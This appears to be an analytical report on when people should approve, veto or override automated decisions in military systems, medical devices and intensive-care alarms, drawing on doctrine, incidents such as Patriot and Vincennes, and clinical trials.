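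According to the programme's question-and-answer page, DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage* (2025), the medic identifies the casualty as a candidate, places the robot, changes its tools, makes manual scans and gives blood and fluids. The medic can also report where the wound is, which the software can use to decide where to look first. The software may guide the medic through a task, but the medic is not allowed to steer the robot or choose the procedure. The programme does not cover automated resuscitation, so a MASH robot would still need a medic or a system like PACC-MAN to resuscitate the casualty.

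In *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, DARPA programme manager Willis (2025) rules out any approach that aims for less than full surgical autonomy or needs a medic to watch the patient continuously afterwards. DARPA accepts periodic checks but prefers designs that need few of them.

The threshold formula helps explain this choice. A medic who can't locate an internal bleed will miss nearly all of the robot's errors about its location, so m is close to 1 and asking for approval would only cause delay. The argument is weaker for the decision whether to operate at all. By the final phase, DARPA requires more than 95% of the system's positive findings, and more than 95% of its negative ones, to be right, but those percentages depend on how many patients are bleeding. If half the test animals are bleeding, a detector that catches 95% of bleeds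 and correctly clears 95% of patients without one just reaches 95% on both measures. But if 900 of 1,000 suspected casualties are bleeding, the same detector would correctly clear 95 and wrongly clear 45, so about a third of those it cleared would have an untreated bleed.

The 90% figure is realistic, since DARPA reports that just over 10% of evacuations for suspected torso bleeding in the wars after 2001 were unnecessary. The agency also hopes a negative result will let soldiers return to duty sooner. A medic should therefore keep checking the soldiers whom the machine has cleared. Taking their pulse and using a blood-pressure cuff may be enough.

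None of this is close to being used on people. The 36-month programme includes tests on large animals, excludes research on human subjects, and ends with only a preliminary design for a portable version. In DARPA's separate *Surgical Competition*, a surgeon stays involved for longer, with robots first assisting in operations and eventually performing them independently.

### When the link fails

A distant doctor could supervise several of these machines, but only while the radio works. During two of the ReFit journeys, staff monitored the system from the laboratory and controlled a pump giving anaesthetic. They did not change the treatment ReFit was giving, so remote override of the resuscitation itself remains untested in ReFit.

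If a remote doctor has to approve each dose, a lost link stops treatment. At PACC-MAN's rate of 8.5 interventions an hour, a one-hour outage would mean eight or nine missed adjustments. PACC-MAN avoids this by running its algorithms entirely on the device, but those adjustments then happen without the doctor. If a medic is on board and can see the display, a person is still on the loop. Otherwise, the only human control is the limits that somebody set before departure.

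That situation may become common. Pinsky and colleagues cite a 2023 report in the *Economist* that supply drones had carried wounded people to field hospitals from up to 45 km away, and they see unmanned evacuation as a future use for their system. On such a flight, nobody could plug a loose cable back in when the alarm sounded. The machine would need a second sensor, or a fallback dose safe enough for the rest of the journey.

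An outage also prevents a remote operator from changing the target pressure. ReFit's operator can set any target, and the right one depends on the injury. Doctors often accept a lower pressure while a patient is still bleeding, but an injured brain may need a higher one. Suppose a medic sets a target of 60 mmHg for a soldier with a torso wound, and signs of a head injury appear after take-off. The software would keep dosing correctly for 60 mmHg and its display would stay green, even though that target was now wrong. A medic on board could change the target in seconds, but on an unmanned flight the soldier would have to wait until the link returned or the aircraft landed.

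## When must military operators approve, stop or override an automated decision?

Armed forces have written rules about which decisions need a person, because a weapon that loses contact with its operator might go on choosing what to attack. Most of the systems these rules cover are automated weapons or software that suggests targets, not digital twins in the strict sense. A Patriot air-defence battery, for example, tracks an aircraft and forecasts its path, but keeps no model of that aircraft's condition. The rules are still relevant to autonomous twins, because the people supervising them would face the same kind of decision.

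### Judgement without a person in every loop

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop them.

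An operator can select a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a group. Approving attacks on every aircraft of a certain model does not count here as selecting a target, because the weapon would then select the individual aircraft.

The design of both kinds of weapon must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this wording has not changed since the first version in 2012. The Arms Control Association points out that neither version explains what "appropriate levels" are.

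The directive expressly provides for weapons that select targets by themselves, so the phrase does not require a human in every loop. People can exercise their judgement beforehand. For example, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to destroy radars in an empty stretch of desert within the next 20 minutes has judged the place, the time and the type of target, and the weapon picks the radar. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told The Washington Times (2024) that having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible, but that someone who understood the technology's limits would always take responsibility for deploying it. Even specialists sometimes read the rule as stricter than it is. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, describes the directive as mandating human involvement in all engagements.

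Under the directive's rule for stepping in, a weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement (a fallback) or get further input from the operator (a hand-back). In the desert example, a weapon that has found no radar after 20 minutes must do one or the other.

A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if the operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the weapon can fire its whole salvo in 10 seconds and the operator needs 15 to understand what is happening, a stop button does not make it operator-supervised.

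Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Several kinds are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the systems target equipment, not people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

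The exemption for fast defence makes sense, but it means the weapons whose operators have the least time to catch an error do not get the highest level of scrutiny. The directive sets no acceptable error rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and states that reducing risk to an acceptable level does not mean never firing.

### An overdue revision

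The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update.

Sources also disagree about whether the Pentagon had already weakened the rule. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a January memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. It seems doubtful that the memo removed it from the directive itself. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) still described the directive as the Pentagon's core policy on the subject in a letter to the Defense Secretary on 12 June, and the president's order implies that there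 is still a directive to update. The memo may still have changed priorities inside the department. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. That would make the phrase harder to remove but would not clarify what it means.

### The British approach

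Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, calls for "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, arguing that almost any concept could turn out well or badly depending on choices made during its life.

The British phrase "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels", even though "control" sounds stronger than "judgment". In 2022 a member of the House of Lords asked the government how it would turn the British phrase into guidance on particular weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). The two policies differ more clearly in scope. The Ministry of Defence says its policy governs the adoption of AI across the department, while the American directive excludes cyber operations and anything that is not a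 weapon system. A program that only recommends targets could therefore fall under the British policy but outside the American one.

### From policy to firing rules

US air-defence doctrine gives crews a weapon control status, which determines what they may do about an aircraft they haven't identified. This is more specific than a phrase like "appropriate levels", which a crew can't apply to a radar contact.

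| Status | The crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Any aircraft not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only aircraft identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order |

Choosing a status sets the threshold for firing. Suppose shooting down a harmless aircraft does four times as much harm as letting an attacker through. By the earlier rule for acting without an answer, firing is the better choice only if the chance that the aircraft is harmless is below 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. If 95% of unidentified aircraft over a front line are hostile, that chance is 5%, so weapons free meets the test. It fails near a busy airport where perhaps 5% are hostile, because the chance that the aircraft is harmless is then about 95%.

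The operating mode is a separate setting. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and an operator has to order it, which is a consent rule. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless an operator stops it, which is a veto rule. A commander can combine a cautious status with automatic mode, or a less cautious status with semi-automatic mode, so a crew has to know both settings to predict what the weapon will do.

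Crews can also receive orders to stop. After "cease fire", they start no new engagements, but missiles already in the air continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it means the crew must also try to stop missiles in flight. If a weapon can abort in flight, the crew has until impact to override the decision, not just until launch.

Planners reserve corridors and altitudes for friendly aircraft returning to base, and a commander can tighten the weapons control status there while the aircraft pass through. Where and when an aircraft is flying also gives the crew evidence about it that doesn't depend on the radar's classification.

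An operator cannot intervene through a lost data link. The 2012 version of the directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from engaging targets that an operator had not already selected if communications failed. The policy section of the 2023 version no longer states this rule, but much of its effect remains. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would have such a mode, so it would need senior approval unless another exemption applied.

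Choosing what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator is hard because an enemy can jam the link on purpose. Jamming would stop the mission if the drone is set to fly home, and would remove human control if it is set to attack by itself. Letting the drone finish an attack on a target that an operator has already selected is a reasonable compromise when the target is a warship at sea, but less so when it is a vehicle that may have driven into a crowd since the link failed.

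### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, described how it happened:

1. As the Tornado descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had.
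2. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself. It received no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power.
3. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through another unit and lacked the full picture of the airspace.
4. The screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

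The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, before deciding whether to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a further order.

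The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Counting the two friendly aircraft, nearly one in five of its 11 targets was friendly. The panel noted that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. It recommended involving operators more, with new software, displays and training to support this.

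So many friendly aircraft were flying that even a very accurate classifier would have produced dangerous errors. Suppose friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights past a battery while the enemy fires 10 missiles. A computer that recognises every missile and mistakes 0.1% of aircraft for missiles will report 20 missiles, 10 of which will be friendly aircraft. An operator who has heard that the computer is 99.9% accurate would naturally believe each report, although half are wrong.

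The Tornado case also shows that adding a human check can achieve very little. The crew decided to fire, but almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it. In the threshold formula, m, the share of errors a person fails to correct, would be close to 1. A second operator at the same screen would probably have agreed with the first. A data link to headquarters or a map of friendly flights would have been more useful, because either could have provided evidence that the classification was wrong.

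### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew shot the airliner down within minutes, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's reports with the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system.

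The airliner was transmitting a civilian identification code. One operator reported a military code, probably because the device that read the codes was still pointed at the airport and had picked up another aircraft. The crew associated the military code with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the report spread through the control room. Someone suggested the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain acknowledged the suggestion, but the aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

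Crew members then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show that it climbed throughout. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that it might be a threat.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they expected, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The displays also made altitude harder to follow, because the large screens did not show it and operators had to read it as a changing number on a small one.

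Aegis supplied largely correct data, from which people drew the wrong conclusion. It did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the incident was not quite a case of people rejecting a machine's correct advice, although the study of West Point cadets described earlier uses it as an example of that.

The remedy is therefore different from the one for Patriot. Requiring a person's approval would have changed nothing, since the captain gave it. A display showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped, and so might software that raised an alarm when the crew's spoken reports disagreed with the radar. A person outside the fight might also have helped. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft and judged it not to be a threat. That captain was not fighting gunboats, which is a reason to get the second opinion from someone under less pressure.

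### Checkpoints at five levels of autonomy

In *Losing the Loop* (April 2026), Annett and Giordano proposed matching the human role to the system's autonomy. They work at the National Defense University but were giving their own views.

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Decide, after checking the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decide, after questioning the software's assumptions |
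| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watch, with fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Set the constraints during design and authorisation |
| 5. High | Directs itself in complex environments | Test it beforehand and set limits through doctrine |

Annett and Giordano argue that risk grows when people are less engaged, not simply when the machine has more autonomy. This fits the Tornado case, in which a person was present but had little to contribute. They recommend compulsory human approval at defined "escalation thresholds", outputs that people can understand, and logs that others can audit. They would also vary autonomy with the mission, involving people more when the risk is high and giving the machine more freedom when time is short.

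Decisions are often both high-risk and urgent. The Patriot crew had a minute, and lives were at stake whether they fired or not. The proposal doesn't resolve the conflict between risk and urgency, give values for the escalation thresholds or report a test. A commander would have to set the missing rules, for example by requiring approval for any shot into a friendly flight corridor unless impact is less than 20 seconds away.

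Army Cyber Command is trying a more gradual approach, expanding autonomy one task at a time. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, its commander, described the practice at a conference in October 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch AI agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. For now, Eubank said, all the work has a human in the loop, and every team of agents checks in with a human team daily.

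Parts of this arrangement may be closer to having a human on the loop, because a daily check-in is different from approving each action. The agents' speed also makes checking difficult. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check-in would cover about three months of human work, and staff could review only a sample or a summary.

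Still, building a record task by task is a sound way to set a threshold for routine work. An agent that sorts thousands of network alerts a week soon makes enough decisions to measure its error rate. The method is much weaker for rare decisions, such as whether to attack another country's network, because the board might never see enough examples.

### The targeting dispute of 2026

The argument over delegation became public in early 2026. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February Hegseth directed the department to designate it a supply-chain risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the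 company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but said that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon.

Software that recommends targets to people is a more immediate concern. Because the directive covers only weapon systems, a separate planning program may fall outside it even if officers approve most of its suggestions. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the software that links finding a target to striking it should itself be treated as a weapon system. A House subcommittee has drafted language on software used for planning, developing targets, choosing weapons or recommending attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants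 Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Witnesses at a congressional human rights commission hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) consists of people from campaign groups, think tanks and a university, with no serving military official to give the other side.

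Arithmetic alone makes their warning plausible. An officer who receives 100 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each. An officer who receives 1,000 has 29 seconds for each and is in much the same position as the Patriot crew, with perhaps enough time to read the software's summary but not to check the evidence behind it.

The dispute also involves a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Allegations that AI chose the school as a target or led people to misidentify it have not been established. The Pentagon's wider use of AI decision aids does not prove that one played a part in this strike.

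To settle the question, investigators would need to find out how the site got onto a target list, how old the information about it was, whether software recommended it, and what the people who approved the strike saw. The answers would also determine the remedy. If an old database wrongly listed the building as military, an officer using the same database would have made the same mistake without AI, and the remedy would be to check the records. If software misread a recent image, an officer with time to examine the image might have noticed the error.

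### Speed and judgement

The best argument for delegating more decisions to machines is that some attacks leave no time for approval. If 20 missiles will reach a ship within a minute and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only 12, and the other eight missiles get through. The White House says AI can also make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians, and that rival powers are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. People also make terrible mistakes on their own, as the Vincennes crew did.

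The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The milestones Vincent lists cover staffing, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but do not cover when a person has to step in.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes a persuasive case that software should only inform a decision to fire in close combat. In 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos mistakenly gave permission to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that software might have flagged contradictions in those reports, but argues that soldiers in close combat have to infer what people intend from context. For example, a child crouching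 by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. The Patriot and Vincennes cases suggest some caution even there, since both involved aircraft. The sensors could easily search the sky, but it was full of friendly or civilian traffic, so it was hard to tell whose aircraft they had detected.

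Gallego warns that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting American troops or an ally's civilians. After such an incident, the United States could lose the use of that ally's bases. The risk of manipulation weakens any argument based on a low error rate in tests, because an opponent will look for the rare conditions in which the weapon fails and create them. Existing safeguards are also imperfect. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reported in October that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

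The case for delegation is therefore strongest for a ship under missile attack in waters with little other traffic, where waiting for approval could sink the ship. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building, because an officer can usually spend an hour finding out who is inside without losing the target.

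## What is gained and lost when people are called in more often?

A lower intervention threshold brings a person in more often, which should catch more of the machine's errors. It also takes staff time and slows decisions, and some people start to ignore the machine or stop using it. A threshold can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, so a figure for time saved means little without a count of errors. The evidence comes from breast screening, insulin pumps, intensive-care alarms and simulated drones, none of which are autonomous digital twins in the strict sense.

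### One radiologist or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, is the nearest thing to a large randomised test of an intervention threshold. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists in this group also used the software to help them spot cancers. The AI group had 53,043 women and the comparison group had 52,872, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

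*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The workload and detection figures in the table come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |
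| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A 44% saving in reading implies that two radiologists read only about one scan in eight. The main worry was that less reading would lead to more cancers appearing between screenings, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not establish that the AI routine reduces these cancers.

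MASAI is weaker evidence about thresholds than its size suggests. Reading fewer scans twice would not by itself find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the help the software gave radiologists. That help may have hidden some harm from using a second reader less often. A radiologist read every scan, however low its score, so the trial tested whether a second person is always necessary and provides little evidence about letting a machine decide alone.

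For every 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer found between screenings. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper argues that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Longer follow-up would be needed to show whether finding them saved lives.

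The same cut-off can also have a different effect when the software changes. The study of software versions compared the one used in MASAI with a newer one on past scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. If only scans scoring 10 went to two readers, the share of these cancers going to a single reader would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. Another update could also raise that share, so a hospital has to measure it again after each one.

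### When a device hands back control too often

The MiniMed 670G, an early automated insulin system, shows what can happen when the threshold for calling a person is too low. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months. The system left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week, mostly because glucose had stayed high, a sensor check had failed, or the user had not entered a finger-prick reading to calibrate the sensor.

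The children's time in the target glucose range still rose from 56% to 65%, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. Their parents had agreed to supervise them closely, and nobody dropped out during the three months.

In ordinary use, many people gave up on automatic mode. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33% by a year. Of the 26 who had stopped by a year, 16 blamed sensor problems and only three blamed a fear of low blood sugar. Other estimates range from nearly a fifth of first-time users, in the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019), to 49% of young users within a year, in a conference abstract by the research nurse Cari Berget.

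*Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020) describes 92 young people who started using the 670G, 28 of whom stopped within six months. They complained most about calibrations, the number of alarms and the time the system took up. The odds of stopping were 2.7 times higher for each extra percentage point of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, so the people with the most to gain were the most likely to stop. The device's rules for leaving automatic mode may have contributed, because it returns control more often to someone whose glucose is often high, but the study did not test this.

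A trial that measures only people who keep using a device will miss the benefit lost when others quit. If automatic mode adds 9 percentage points to time in range, as it did for the children, but a third of users quit and lose the whole gain, the average gain among everyone who started is 6 points. A less demanding system that added only 7 points but kept 95% of its users would have a higher average gain of 6.65 points.

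Regulators first saw the many exits from automatic mode as a safety feature because they regarded ordinary treatment as safe, according to a specialist quoted in The Hospitalist. But people who manage their own insulin make mistakes too. Once regulators accepted that automatic mode was generally safer, they allowed the next system to have fewer rules.

Medtronic designed that system's algorithm, now sold in the 780G, to leave automatic mode less often. It can give automatic correction doses as often as every five minutes, and can make them larger when it detects a meal. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 157 people aged 14 to 75. They averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 95% of their time in automatic mode. Exits were most often caused by users switching automatic mode off, missing a calibration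 or wearing an expired sensor.

These users were older than the children in the 670G study, so the drop from 5.8 exits to 1.2 is not a fair measure of the improvement. A randomised crossover trial, *A comparison of two hybrid closed-loop systems in adolescents and young adults* (2021), gave 113 people each system for 12 weeks. Daytime glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 37% of the time with the 670G and 34% with the new algorithm. It was below 54 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, for 0.50% of the time with the 670G and 0.46% with the new algorithm. The trial can't separate the effect of fewer hand-backs from that of the automatic corrections, but patients did no worse on these measures when they had less to do themselves.

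### Alarms that nobody answers

Intensive-care monitors sound alarms even more often. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite studies in which fewer than 23% of alarms were actionable. They define an alarm as actionable if staff respond within a certain time with a treatment to counter the patient's deterioration, so moving a slipped sensor back into place does not count. At their hospital, the Charité in Berlin, the logs held about 13.5 million alarms for 7,163 intensive-care patients, or nearly 1,900 each, although only one unit's logs were complete.

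*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* cites a higher estimate, that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Such figures depend on whether researchers count only false alarms or also include accurate ones that require no action, such as an alarm for a dip in oxygen too brief to need treatment.

Staff learn to ignore alarms like these, which is known as alarm fatigue. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), pairs of nursing students watched how staff in an Israeli hospital reacted to monitors. Staff in the adult unit responded to only half of the alarms, even though the study counted a glance at the monitor as a response and excluded alarms that the observers judged irrelevant. At home, about a quarter of parents of children with diabetes admitted not responding to repeated glucose alarms, according to a survey described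 in *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*.

A more sensitive alarm can protect fewer patients if staff answer a smaller share of its calls. Suppose one alarm sounds for 98 of every 100 emergencies, but staff answer only half of its calls, so they reach 49 patients in time. With a stricter alarm that sounds for 90, they would reach more patients if they answered more than about 54% of its calls.

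Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether cutting the alarms that need no action reduces fatigue or missed responses. The Israeli hospital let nurses set the alarm limits, which had been the doctors' job. The response rate stayed at 50% in the adult unit and rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit, a change small enough to be due to chance. A nursing manual may have helped slightly more. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses silenced, ignored or answered late fell from 61% to 53%. Both studies changed how staff handled alarms, but neither tested the effect of removing most of the needless ones.

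### Where fewer calls start to cost something

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured what is gained and lost by calling people in more often, using recorded alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. Their software can let an alarm sound, silence it or pass it on for review. The main test used 137 alarms that experts had judged real and 345 judged false. The table gives averages over three versions of the model, rounded to whole alarms.

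| Setting | False alarms silenced | Real alarms silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 258 (75%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Looser | 302 (87%) | 12 (9%) |

The cautious setting silences 129 false alarms for every real one. Moving to the looser setting silences another 44 false alarms but also 10 more real ones, or four to five false alarms for every real one. That is much worse than the looser setting's overall average of 25 false alarms per real one, so the average alone would be misleading.

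Even the figures for the cautious setting may be too optimistic. When Syed and Yasaei divided the full set of 5,037 alarms differently and trained the model 15 times, that setting silenced 57% of false alarms and 4.5% of real ones. They used only recordings, so they couldn't test whether nurses would answer the remaining alarms faster.

Cutting calls to a person can improve both safety and efficiency as long as the calls removed rarely help anyone. Some of the 670G's hand-backs were of this kind, and so, apparently, were many of the second readings in MASAI. Both can also improve when the person called is worse at the decision than the machine, as in the invented example of 1,000 decisions, where reviewing everything more than doubled the errors. Once the useless calls are gone, each further cut removes some that mattered, so the hospital saves staff time but makes patients less safe.

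A hospital can find out which side of that point it is on by looking at the calls that only the more sensitive setting would produce. If 500 such calls led nurses to change one dose, removing those calls would do little harm unless the original dose would have been fatal. If they led to 50 changes, someone has to check how many were right.

### How many systems can one person watch?

Staff time also limits how many twins one person can supervise. The simple estimate from robotics uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a system can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. The estimate is

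neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs its operator for three, one person can handle 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4 drones. While one drone flies alone, the operator can spend three minutes on each of the other three.

A lower threshold shortens the neglect time. If the drone called the operator in after four and a half minutes, the estimate would fall to 2.5 drones per operator, so the operator would have to give up one or two drones. By that estimate, running the same number of drones would take 60% more staff. The extra calls would be justified only if they prevented enough harm.

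The estimate of four also assumes that the drones take turns, which real ones do not. Suppose that the nine and three minutes are only averages, that both times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and that the operator deals with one drone at a time. Queues then form quickly:

| Drones per operator | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, over all calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
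| 2 | 25% | 45 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 4 | 65% | 3 minutes 7 seconds |

Workload alone doesn't show how many drones an operator can supervise. With four drones, the operator is idle about a fifth of the time, yet answers 55% of calls too late if each drone must have attention within a minute. With two drones, the figure is 18%, and an operator who must never be late can watch only one.

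Simultaneous failures are worse. If jamming makes all four drones lose their position at once, the operator finishes with the first after three minutes and the last after 12. If each drone crashes unless someone deals with it within five minutes, the operator saves only one. The same would happen to a nurse supervising four pumps on a ward if their shared network failed. Calculations based on average call rates don't reveal this risk, because they assume that the systems fail independently.

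In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervision of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied these delays by simulating several drones. They added three kinds of waiting to the estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise: the time operators take to reorient themselves, queues, and the time a drone waits because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. The estimate fell by up to 67%, mainly because of the last kind. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only by exception, it fell by 36%. With these reductions, an estimate of four drones would fall to between one and three. The percentages are specific to that simulation, but a hospital planning to have one nurse supervise several twins should expect delays from the same three causes.

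### Disasters that averages hide

A critic could accept every figure above and still object that averages hide rare disasters. Suppose that letting a twin act alone more often prevents 50 minor harms in every 10,000 decisions but raises the number of disasters from one to two. If a disaster is a thousand times worse than a minor harm, the change does 20 times as much harm as good. Yet there would be a 37% chance that no disaster occurred in a trial of 5,000 decisions under the new policy, and the results might well show an improvement.

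The objection is sound, and answering it takes a lot of data. If a harm occurs at rate r per decision, observers need about 3/r decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Comparing two policies takes about 23.5/r decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that one policy doubles the rate, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate of harm | Decisions needed to see it once | Decisions per group needed to detect a doubling |
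|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2,350 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 235,000 |

Even a trial as large as MASAI is too small to reliably confirm the 12% reduction observed in cancers between screenings. If that were the true reduction, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming it. There is even less evidence on insulin systems. Carlson and colleagues saw no severe low blood sugar in 14,134 days of use, the equivalent of only 39 years of use by one person. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about eight severe episodes a year among 100 users.

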